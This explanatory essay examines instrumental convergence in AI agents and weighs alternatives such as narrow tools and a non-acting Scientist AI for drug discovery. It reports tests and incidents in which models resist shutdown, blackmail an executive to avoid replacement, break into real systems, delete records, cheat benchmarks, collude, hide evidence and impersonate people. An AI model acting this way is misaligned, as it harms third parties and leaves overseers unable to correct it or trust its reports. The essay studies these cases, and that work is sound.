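*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) introduced InstrumentalEval, a set of written tasks that measures how often language models pursue instrumental goals such as copying themselves or avoiding shutdown. In one case, a model asked to make money began trying to replicate itself. Models trained mainly by reinforcement learning pursued such goals more often than models trained mainly on people's preferences. Because the tasks are written scenarios, the results are better evidence of what models will consider than of what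 a working agent would do.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether models keep to bounded targets. In some simulations, a model had to hold a quantity near a set level, as a body regulates its temperature, and too much was as bad as too little. The models often managed this for many turns and then began pushing the quantity ever higher. When they had several objectives, they tended to drop all but one, and they seldom recovered. Going past the target did not help them, so instrumental reasoning doesn't explain why they did it. An agent told to run ten tests might similarly run more with nothing to gain.

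In spring 2025 the AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage, gave four agents, each with its own computer, the open-ended goal of choosing a charity and raising as much money as they could for it. In about a month they raised roughly $2,000, mostly for Helen Keller International, which works on nutrition and eyesight. They set up a fundraising page and advertised it on social media, but lost a lot of time to routine problems with documents and accounts. Their honesty is only weak evidence of good motives, because agents that struggled to share a document had little chance of stealing anything, which made their best rogue option almost worthless in Carlsmith's comparison.

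Some tests vary the instructions. In 2024 Apollo Research told models to achieve a goal at all costs and gave them a chance to deceive their overseers. When the researchers removed the "at all costs" emphasis, deception became rarer, but some models still did it. Palisade Research (2025) gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the prompt also told o3 to allow the shutdown, it interfered in seven of 100.

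Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, and the interference stopped. They concluded that the models had been confused about which instruction took priority. Palisade later found that some models still resisted shutdown under clearer instructions. For o3 at least, the tendency to finish the problems was weak enough for one sentence to override it. An agent whose only goal was to finish would have interfered despite the instruction.

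Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) included a test of whether models would try to survive when their goal didn't depend on it. Researchers had 16 models handle email at invented companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs. In some versions, the emails made clear that the replacement would pursue the same goal, and models still resorted to blackmail. An agent that cared only about the goal would have lost nothing by being replaced. The models were probably acting out a character who wants to survive, or had come to value survival for its own sake, and instrumental convergence explains neither.

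Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests. Its 2026 follow-up describes agents that altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. Some acted against a user's instructions to protect another model or to influence an evaluation. Protecting another model is on neither Omohundro's list nor Bostrom's. It could be instrumental if the other model would help with the task. To find out, a tester would have to remove that benefit, as the 2025 researchers did with survival.

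### Break-ins during security exercises

The best-documented real incidents began as narrow tasks, capture-the-flag exercises in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents after reviewing 141,006 runs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, added a fourth. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

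| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 systems installed, and got into a security company's database | Repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed the exercise included it |
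| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' accounts | Ran checks, wrongly concluded that it was in a copy of the internet, and stopped when it realised its mistake |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |

Mythos 5 came closest to the behaviour that the instrumental convergence argument describes, because it sought money, without being asked to, for a task that had nothing to do with money. It needed a phone number to open the account required to publish its software, so it tried to get money for the number through online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. But it sought only enough for one phone number. When these attempts failed, it found a free way to open the account and stopped looking for money.

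Anthropic first explained the incidents as honest mistakes by models that believed they were in a simulation, but it withdrew that explanation in September. Researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs one at a time, without the earlier part of the run. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the task. Anthropic calls the model's reasoning during the task biased, meaning that it interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

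Biased reasoning can make a model that dislikes causing harm behave like one that doesn't care. Suppose the model believes with probability s that its target is real, and that attacking a real target has a cost of h by its own values. The expected cost is

c = s × h.

Suppose also that the attack would raise a model's chance of success by 0.24, the gain from stealing a second billion dollars in the drug-testing example. Two models dislike harm equally, with h at 0.5. The first puts s at 0.9, so its expected loss from attacking is 0.45, more than the gain, and it stops. The second persuades itself that s is only 0.1, which lowers its expected loss to 0.05, so it attacks.

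Bias probably doesn't fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour. When researchers restarted it partway through the run with clearer signs that the internet was real, it became more willing to acknowledge possible harm. But its behaviour hardly changed, which suggests that h was low too. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better to evidence, going ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

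Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, but that rate is weak evidence of how a model behaves once it is in such a situation. Anthropic later built an exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the systems it was permitted to use. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. At 30 per cent, the chance of at least one such action in ten runs is 97 per cent. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave better in a real network.

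After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Because the search started from signs of internet access, it provides little evidence about misconduct inside closed tests.

The early version of Opus 4.6 had at least tried to stop. Its case suggests an easy precaution, giving every agent a working way to abandon a task and report why.

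### Agents that worked together

The largest incident happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running tens of thousands of agents, many of them on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Agents could not solve some of these exercises by legitimate means. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but many found a way to exchange messages. Some then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

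In *Who Taught the Models to Do That?*, Breunig (2026) quotes an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. An agent got stuck on an impossible task and began looking for ways to cheat. It found a message board where other agents were already cheating on their own tasks, and joined one of their projects.

According to *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026), 1,196 agents found the board, and within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked for the whole benchmark. Leech and Fraser report that more than 700 agents used the board to discuss cheating, but Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that 700 worked together to attack Hugging Face. Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find only a few agents that had escaped separately.

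If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6 per cent of the agents found the board, but about 59 per cent of those then discussed cheating. Most of the agents that didn't find it may have done the same if they had, but those that found it were not a random sample, since an agent already looking for a way to cheat was more likely to come across it.

Leech and Fraser report that the agents also went to great lengths to tamper with evidence, whereas Anthropic found no concealment in its four incidents. The argument would predict that agents hide evidence if they expect their operators to stop them. Leech and Fraser also report self-sacrifice, which is harder to explain. An agent that wanted only to finish its own exercise would gain nothing by giving up that chance so that another agent could finish a different one. The agents may have shared a broader goal, or their training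 may have taught them to cooperate even when it did not help them.

*The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) gives some support to the second explanation. In May, OpenAI was training a model to collaborate with other agents and to keep trying when a task seemed impossible. It sometimes accidentally gave the model impossible tasks, such as ones that needed the internet when the model had no connection. Patel describes three successive groups of agents between May and July, the last of which took over part of OpenAI's systems.

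In other incidents, agents deceived people. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages and impersonated its administrator. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents invented human identities and used them to manipulate people. A research agent that wrote to the FDA under invented names would be using much the same kind of deception.

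### Gathering means, recklessness or habit

Commentators disagree about whether these incidents confirm the instrumental convergence argument. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) calls the OpenAI incident "exactly what has been predicted". Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, replies that OpenAI had not properly restricted its agents, which followed a logical path to an outside server. Better restrictions would probably have prevented the attack, but weak ones explain only why the agents could get out. Omohundro described agents that would take such a path because it helped them finish their task.

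The most thorough sceptic is Arepo (2026), who argues in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* that writers have defined instrumental convergence so vaguely that it may never have made a meaningful prediction. Arepo also argues that the idea predicts AI behaviour poorly even on the best reading they could find. Arepo, who is not a specialist, criticises recent uses of the idea, including to explain the Hugging Face attack, and would replace it with a framework based more closely on evidence.

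The charge of vagueness has some merit. Every task involves steps that are means to something, so a defender of instrumental convergence could count any successful plan as confirmation. Under a stricter test, agents would have to acquire things that nobody offered them, take more than the task needs, and keep what they took afterwards. Mythos 5 did the first when it looked for money. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of its four incidents, which counts against the other two. OpenAI's agents come closer to meeting all three, because they built a means of communication that was useful for many tasks and used it for months.

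Even so, much of what the agents did was poor instrumental reasoning. Opus 4.7 could not have completed its task by breaking into a real company's database, which would hardly contain text that the exercise had hidden on a fictional machine. The attack made sense only because the model wrongly assumed the company was part of the exercise. In *Misguided power-seeking*, Brad Taylor (2026) expects more cases like this, in which a model is skilled at separate steps such as hacking but bad at judging whether they serve a larger plan. Such a model could do real damage while attempting something that had no chance of success. This is a reason to be cautious about Carlsmith's comparison, since an agent that misjudges its chances may try to seize power when a rational one would not.

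Recklessness, the second problem that Anthropic identified, is a tendency to keep working on a task even when doing so could cause harm. It partly overlaps with the instrumental explanation, since an agent that gives no weight to side effects will be reckless whenever a harmful step helps with its task. The two explanations differ when the harmful step is useless, because a careful maximiser would leave it out but a reckless agent might take it anyway, as Opus 4.7 did when it deleted records.

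A third explanation is that training made the behaviour a habit. Breunig complains that news reports exaggerated the models' independence and left out the people who trained them. OpenAI's job advertisements describe its models as persistent, proactive and able to collaborate with other agents, which are the qualities the attack required.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the incentives behind such habits. The analysis resembles the earlier example of a model that gets more reward by overspending when graders often miss it. Baum adds that a model trained this way may come to treat a safety rule as an obstacle rather than as evidence of what its developers want. Further training can then make the model less safe by making it better at evading the monitor.

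Baum also argues that training can favour motivated reasoning when nobody grades the reasoning. Suppose a model trains on 100 exercises and finds signs in ten of them that its target is real. Each success is worth one point, and the model succeeds 60 per cent of the time if it continues and gets nothing if it stops. If it stops in those ten, it scores 54 points on average. If it explains the signs away and continues, it scores 60, as long as no monitor penalises it. Training therefore makes such explanations more common, even though it rewards only the result.

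Anthropic looked for this pattern in its own training and found biased reasoning in some runs, but the reasoning did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the exercises were not directly rewarding it. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. Adding more exercises designed to teach good conduct reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. Baum warns that this may not be enough, because a model that can recognise such exercises may learn to behave well only in them.

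The task alone cannot explain the difference between the 80 and 30 per cent rates, because all three models had the same task and the same reason to go outside its limits. They differed in training, and perhaps in how readily they recognised a test. The goal gives an agent a reason to break a limit, but whether the agent acts on that reason depends heavily on what else it learned in training.

The way people score a task can strengthen an agent's reason to cheat. If an exercise gives credit only for the hidden text, an agent that can't find it legitimately will score nothing by being honest, so even a slim chance of success can make cheating worthwhile. If the scorers gave half credit for correctly reporting that an exercise has no legitimate solution, cheating would raise the agent's expected score only if its chance of success were above 50 per cent. A medical agent also needs credit for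 correctly reporting that none of the researchers' candidate drugs works, because it has no reason to tell them so if they reward only a successful drug.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Minsky imagined a machine that turned the Earth into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The conjecture, which limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate, remained open from 1859 until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude. Binder (2026) notes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that Alpöge used internal Claude models that were not on sale to the public.

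*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge says he was already trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and that he guided the search towards a similar setting for the full problem. He says Claude then suggested decisive steps and "far outpaced" him near the end. His timeline begins with a related announcement by OpenAI on 6 October and ends with a proof of a more general version of the conjecture on 16 November. *No. 035* (Torres, 2026) reports that Quanta Magazine contrasted this work, which took months of repeated guidance from an expert, with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

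Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof is valid and proves the right statement. One independent program checked the full proof in less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

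Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much computing power the search used. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge did not disclose it. The blogger had spent about $1,300 on AI subscriptions for a smaller result and guesses that the proof took at least 1,000 times as much computation, which would cost about $1.3 million at the same price. If the true amount were 1,000 times higher still, the cost would be $1.3 billion, which is close to the budget of the agent in the drug-testing example and far less than the resources of the whole Earth.

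Minsky's story therefore overstated how much computing this proof required, though nobody could have known that in advance. Shortly before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof around 2035. Given that forecast, a machine whose only goal was the proof would have had strong reason to seek more computers. After finding the proof, it could have used them only to check the result, which took little computing.

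The success supports the claim that resources help. An ordinary subscription would probably not have been enough, and Anthropic had built up large computing resources before Alpöge began. People raised the money and bought the computers, as they do for most research. They also chose the problem and could have stopped the work at any time.

For the same reasons, the proof hardly tests the claim that an agent would gather resources for itself. Claude already had powerful computers and an expert who wanted the same result, so its honest plan was a good one. Minsky's machine had a single final goal and nobody to restrain it. A fair test would need an agent that was short of computing power, had a chance to take more and believed it would get away with it. The security exercises came closer to those conditions.

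In an earlier attempt, which Anthropic described in August, a member of staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude did not prove it, but it improved a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 per cent of certain key values behave as Riemann predicted, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2 per cent. Mathematicians value partial results, so Claude had something worthwhile to report even though it could not complete the task. The agents stuck on ExploitGym did not, because that exercise gives credit only for the hidden text.

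A proof-seeking agent could also exploit a fault in the checking software to pass off a false proof as a real one. Some mathematicians and programmers began to worry about this in 2026. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean and wrote one of the programs that checked Alpöge's proof, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not yet seen an agent attempt it unless somebody had explicitly asked it to. He says that 36 checking programs are now available for comparison. A false proof would have to exploit a fault in each program that checked it, whereas a false cure may have to get through only one main trial, which can take years.

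## Does curing a disease need one agent pursuing the whole goal?

The agent in the drug-testing example chose candidates, paid for trials and looked for money on its own. A company could instead use many AI systems, each with one narrow task, and let people decide what to do with the results. None of these systems would have the cure as its final goal, so none would have that agent's reasons to gather money, laboratories or influence. This answer to the instrumental convergence argument works only if the systems can do research hard enough to cure a disease and do not together behave like the single agent they replace.

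### Services with narrow tasks

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the fullest version of the proposal. It describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services that together could cover every task people want to automate, including the development of new services. Agents would be one product among many, and progress would not depend on them. Drexler gives the example of a translation service, which could become better than any human translator and still be safe. It may need to know a great deal about the world, but its task ends with the translated text.

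Drexler also uses the orthogonality thesis to argue against instrumental convergence. If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, a highly intelligent system can have a small goal, such as listing the likely side effects of a compound. He accepts that a wide range of goals give an agent reasons to seek resources, but points out that others do not.

Advice is harder to make safe, because an adviser can influence the person it advises. Suppose plan A has a 50 per cent chance of success if a company adopts it, and plan B has a 40 per cent chance. The company is 30 per cent likely to accept A and 90 per cent likely to accept B. An adviser that gets credit only for successful results would have a 15 per cent chance of success if it recommended A and a 36 per cent chance if it recommended B. It would do better still by exaggerating the case for A until the company agreed. Drexler would have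 the adviser estimate each plan's chance of success if adopted, so it would report 50 and 40 per cent and gain nothing from persuading anyone.

He does not think services remove every risk. They could help somebody build a dangerous agent, and he says researchers need to study how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging among the services.

### One disease programme in five steps

Suppose a company wants a drug that halts Parkinson's disease and divides the work into five steps.

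| Step | Task for an AI tool | Who decides what comes next | How an open-ended aim could return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Rank 50 proteins by the evidence that blocking them would slow the disease | Biologists choose which proteins to test | The company asks for targets that could treat as many diseases as possible |
| Designing molecules | Propose 100 compounds that bind to the chosen protein | Chemists choose which compounds to make | The tool can buy computing time and order compounds until its predictions stop improving |
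| Planning a trial | Estimate how many patients each design needs | The trial's leaders and an ethics committee | The tool gets credit only if the trial succeeds |
| Analysing results | Run an analysis that people fixed before the trial | The company, with advice from independent statisticians | The tool can choose the analysis and gets credit for finding a benefit |
| Applying for approval | Draft the application from a fixed set of records | The company signs it and the regulator decides | The tool gets credit for approval |

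In the last three rows, the aim returns because the company judges the tool by something other than the quality of its work. The tool gains nothing from misleading the regulator if the company checks its draft application against the records, but it gains from leaving out a few deaths if the company rewards it for approvals. The difference can be large even when nobody lies. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of appearing to work in any one analysis. A tool that runs 20 independent analyses and reports the best has about a 40 per cent chance of finding a false benefit.

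Dividing the work can also lead to worse choices. Suppose protein A has a 30 per cent chance of being the right target, but chemists have only a 20 per cent chance of finding a safe compound that blocks it. The overall chance of success is 6 per cent. For protein B, the figures are 20 and 50 per cent, which gives 10 per cent. A tool that assesses only the biology ranks A first, while a planner that considers the whole programme picks B. People can avoid this mistake if they know to ask the chemistry tool about both proteins before they choose.

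### A scientist that does not act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a different way to avoid a single agent. They would build a general system, called Scientist AI, that explains and predicts but has no goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. If asked whether blocking a certain protein would slow Parkinson's disease, the system would give a probability and the explanations behind it.

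Bengio and his co-authors base the proposal on three elements of agency: intelligence, the ability to act, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. They think an AI system needs all three to escape human control. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and it would act only by answering questions.

In research, it would suggest the experiments that are likely to reduce uncertainty most, and people would carry them out. Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely, and an experiment points to the right one with probability p. The expected information gain, in bits, is

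1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

An experiment with p = 0.6 gains 0.03 bits, and one with p = 0.9 gains 0.53. Giving healthy volunteers the disease might give p = 0.99 and gain 0.92 bits, but the formula does not count the harm to them. Bengio's team would therefore use a second copy of the system to estimate the harm from each proposed experiment and reject the dangerous ones.

The team also describes how agency could return. A user could keep asking what an agent would do next to cure the disease, carry out each answer, and feed in the results. The user and the system would then act together as the agent. The research cycle comes fairly close to this, since the results of each experiment are added to the data for the next. But the system looks for informative experiments, not steps towards a cure, and people can decline any experiment.

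*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) has since made a mathematical case for the predictor. The predictor's training data would distinguish "someone claimed that this drug works" from "this drug works", so that it learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. Training would reward it for explaining a fixed set of data and never for what happens after it answers. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, such training would rarely produce a dangerous predictor.

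In a simplified example, if a disaster requires the predictor to understate the danger in 20 separate answers, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong in that way, the chance of all 20 errors is one in 10²⁰. The chance would be far higher if a single flaw caused them all, so the argument depends heavily on whether training could favour such a flaw. The argument also covers only hidden goals in the predictor. LawZero's statement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, is now working on such agents.

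*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that the design will fail in the same ways as agentic AI, and questions whether a system could predict the world without being able to model itself. This matters in medicine because a widely used predictor would affect what it predicts. If it gave a drug a low chance of success, investors might withdraw and the drug would fail. Bengio's 2025 paper suggests asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This keeps the effect out of the prediction, but investors who see the answer could still react to it.

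### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and makes breathing steadily harder. In September, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had dosed the first patient in a phase III trial, which it calls the world's first for a drug developed with generative AI. The programme's division of labour resembles the first rows of the table.

AI did much of the work of choosing the target. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* describes how the researchers trained models on data from patients with lung fibrosis and on scientific reports. They set filters for protein type, novelty and how easily a small molecule could block the protein. The software returned a short list, and the team pursued a protein called TNIK.

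AI also designed the molecule. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains that once the structure of the relevant part of TNIK was known, a generative system proposed compounds that would bind there. The team then tested the drug in cells and animals. The 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues that reported the discovery, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, says it took 18 months to get from finding the target to naming a candidate for further testing. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* credits AI with helping to find the target and improve the compound, with laboratory chemistry used to check the results.

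Doctors run the trials. In phase IIa, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but it also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that forced vital capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. The result is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients, so it could easily change in a larger trial.

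Phase III will be much larger. It will enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and compare the drug with a placebo for 52 weeks, according to a Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026). Xu Zuojun of Peking Union Medical College Hospital leads the trial with two other senior doctors.

Even this programme had a wider aim than treating one disease. *AI-Driven Robotics Laboratory Identifies Pharmacological TNIK Inhibition as a Potent Senomorphic Agent* explains that the search that led to TNIK covered signs of ageing as well as fibrosis. Drugs against ageing often have to begin as treatments for a specific disease to make commercial sense. An agent that developed an obesity drug to pay for research on Huntington's disease would be reasoning in a similar way. In the TNIK programme, people chose the wider aim and built it into the question they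 gave the software.

Rentosertib is good evidence that narrow tools can do valuable parts of drug discovery without an agent in charge. It is weaker evidence that they can cure diseases, since nobody yet knows whether the drug works, and even if it slows the scarring, that would not be a cure. It also doesn't show whether a single agent would have found something better.

### Does hard research need goal-directed search?

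MIRI considers solving problems over a long period to be essentially the same as pursuing a goal. Long projects keep running into unexpected setbacks, so a system that completes them needs the skill to get around obstacles and a disposition to keep trying. Stockfish, the leading chess program, has both within chess. It changes its tactics whenever its opponent interferes, but it always keeps trying to win. A medical system with the same qualities would look for a way around a failed experiment. If an ethics committee refused a trial, the system might look for a way around the committee too.

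Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, makes a related argument in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. Most lines of thought about a hard scientific problem lead nowhere, so a system has to focus on the few that help. He expects it to be hard to build a system that is strategic about its own thoughts but not about the world. He also cites Yudkowsky's view that the best methods for solving the problems we want an AI to solve will readily generalize to problems we would rather it didn't solve. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* applies similar reasoning to new science on the scale of curing cancer, which would involve many unfamiliar obstacles.

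In the online discussion *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Raemon (2022) imagines a list of every plan that might cure cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most of the promising plans would involve acquiring resources. An AI system that only wrote plans could therefore be dangerous to anyone who followed them, even if it had no goal of acting itself.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks. He said the argument clearly fails for beating a chess grandmaster, which programs do safely, and guessed that it also fails for solving the Riemann hypothesis. He granted that it works for taking over the galaxy. He then asked why curing cancer should count as one of the dangerous tasks. People need a lot of agency to do such research, he argued, but evolution made us poor at abstract thinking, which is why machines beat us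 so easily at chess. He concluded that systems less agentic than people might beat us at curing cancer too.

Another reader suggested that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how closely it involves the outside world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, for example, is hard but isolated from the world. Ngo asked why the danger should begin at any particular level of difficulty, and nobody in the exchange could say exactly where it does. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that chess programs are safe because their designers can describe every move available to them, whereas a person who had to win at chess by any means would buy a copy of the chess program Stockfish. Ngo agreed, but said that this example shows what a highly agentic system would do, not how agentic the first system able to cure cancer would have to be.

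The proof Alpöge and Claude produced in November supports Ngo's guess about the Riemann hypothesis, at least when a person directs the work and supplies the computers. Medicine is less self-contained than mathematics, but parts of it can be made almost as self-contained as chess. A tool that can only output molecular structures cannot bribe a regulator, however hard it searches. It can still propose a harmful molecule, so chemists have to test its proposals.

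Soares replied that nobody can write out a plan for a long series of experiments in advance, because each step depends on earlier results. If every experiment has three possible results, a plan for 10 experiments must cover 59,049 sequences, and a plan for 20 must cover about 3.5 billion. Somebody has to keep the goal in mind and choose the next experiment as the results arrive.

That is a good objection to asking a harmless planner for a complete cure, but a person can decide what to do as results come in. In the rentosertib programme, people made these decisions and used software for narrower searches. MIRI's argument is therefore strongest where people can't make them well. If a cure depended on biology that no human understood, researchers could still check whether a drug helped patients, but they might have to approve each experiment on trust.

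### Can the whole have a goal that no part has?

A drug company can pursue approval for a drug even though its chemists want only a stable compound and its statisticians want only clean data. Executives hold the overall goal and reward the others for serving it. A chain of AI tools can work the same way if people take the executives' role, so the tools don't need to have the goal of curing the disease.

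A company might be tempted to automate the executives' work too. A coordinating system could assign tasks to the five tools, read their results and decide what to do next until it found a cure. It would then have the open-ended goal that dividing the work was supposed to remove, and it could use the narrow tools to pursue that goal. The company would not find this problem by checking that each tool was safe.

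The whole chain could also come to serve a goal without a coordinator. Suppose the company has three versions of each tool, which makes 243 combinations, and keeps whichever combination wins the most approvals. The winning trial planner might exclude frail patients, the analysis might report only average side effects, and the application might recommend the drug for everyone. Each choice looks defensible by itself, but together they hide the harm to frail patients, even though no tool has that goal.

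This selection would be slow if the company had to wait ten years for each result, but it could happen quickly in simulations. Bengio and colleagues rule it out for their predictor by not letting the results of using one version influence the choice of the next. A drug company would find that rule hard to follow, because most companies replace tools that produce disappointing results. The company could instead judge each tool on its own task, for example by whether its forecasts of side effects were accurate.

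Drexler argues that collusion between separate systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. The attack on Hugging Face is a reason not to rely on this, but OpenAI's agents had similar training and could all gain from cheating. A molecule designer and a trial analyst that the company judges separately would have less to offer each other.

Bensinger doubts that having people pass work between the tools would solve the problem. A researcher who carries messages from one system to another may not understand their implications, and a technician who runs an experiment for an AI system is in effect just carrying out its instructions. Human decisions are a safeguard only if the people making them understand the choice and can refuse. A chemist choosing among 100 molecules can usually do both, but a manager who approves 500 experiments in a morning can't understand each one.

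### How much time do human decisions cost?

People still have to direct most AI research in medicine. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that experiments have so far confirmed few AI discoveries, although laboratory work has supported suggestions from Google's Co-Scientist in three areas of biomedicine. AI can do more of the work in machine-learning research because the experiments run on computers. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) reports that a paper written entirely by Sakana's system passed peer review at a workshop. That is much easier than curing a disease, but it means that companies may soon be able to choose between dividing research and handing all of it to AI.

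How much keeping people in charge delays a cure depends on how long each step takes. Suppose people need two months at each of the four handovers in the Parkinson's programme. The eight months would add less than 7 per cent to a programme that spends ten years in clinical trials. But if the disease killed 100,000 people a year and the drug would have saved them all, an eight-month delay would mean about 67,000 deaths. A single agent would not avoid all of this delay, because it would also have to wait for regulators and ethics committees.

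In the laboratory, the same caution slows work much more. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British government research funder ARIA, describes AI systems connected to automated laboratories. The systems form a hypothesis, run an experiment, process the result and begin again. ARIA says this work is only starting. If one experiment takes six hours, such a laboratory can run four a day, but only one if each has to wait for a person to approve it in the morning.

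People could recover most of that speed by approving a set of experiments at once instead of approving each one separately. They might allow the system to test any of 200 listed compounds on cells for a month, with a fixed supply of materials and no way to order more. The system would choose which compounds to test first, and people would decide whether to test any of them in animals or patients.

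Drexler sees little competitive pressure to hand over strategic decisions, and a rough calculation mostly supports him in medicine. Early research on the drug rentosertib took 18 months. If a rival let an agent run all of its early research and finished in four and a half months, but its trials still took ten years, the whole process would be about 10 per cent shorter. A company racing for a patent might think the time saved was worth the risk, but it could get much of the same gain by automating the laboratory and leaving decisions about patients, money and regulators to people.
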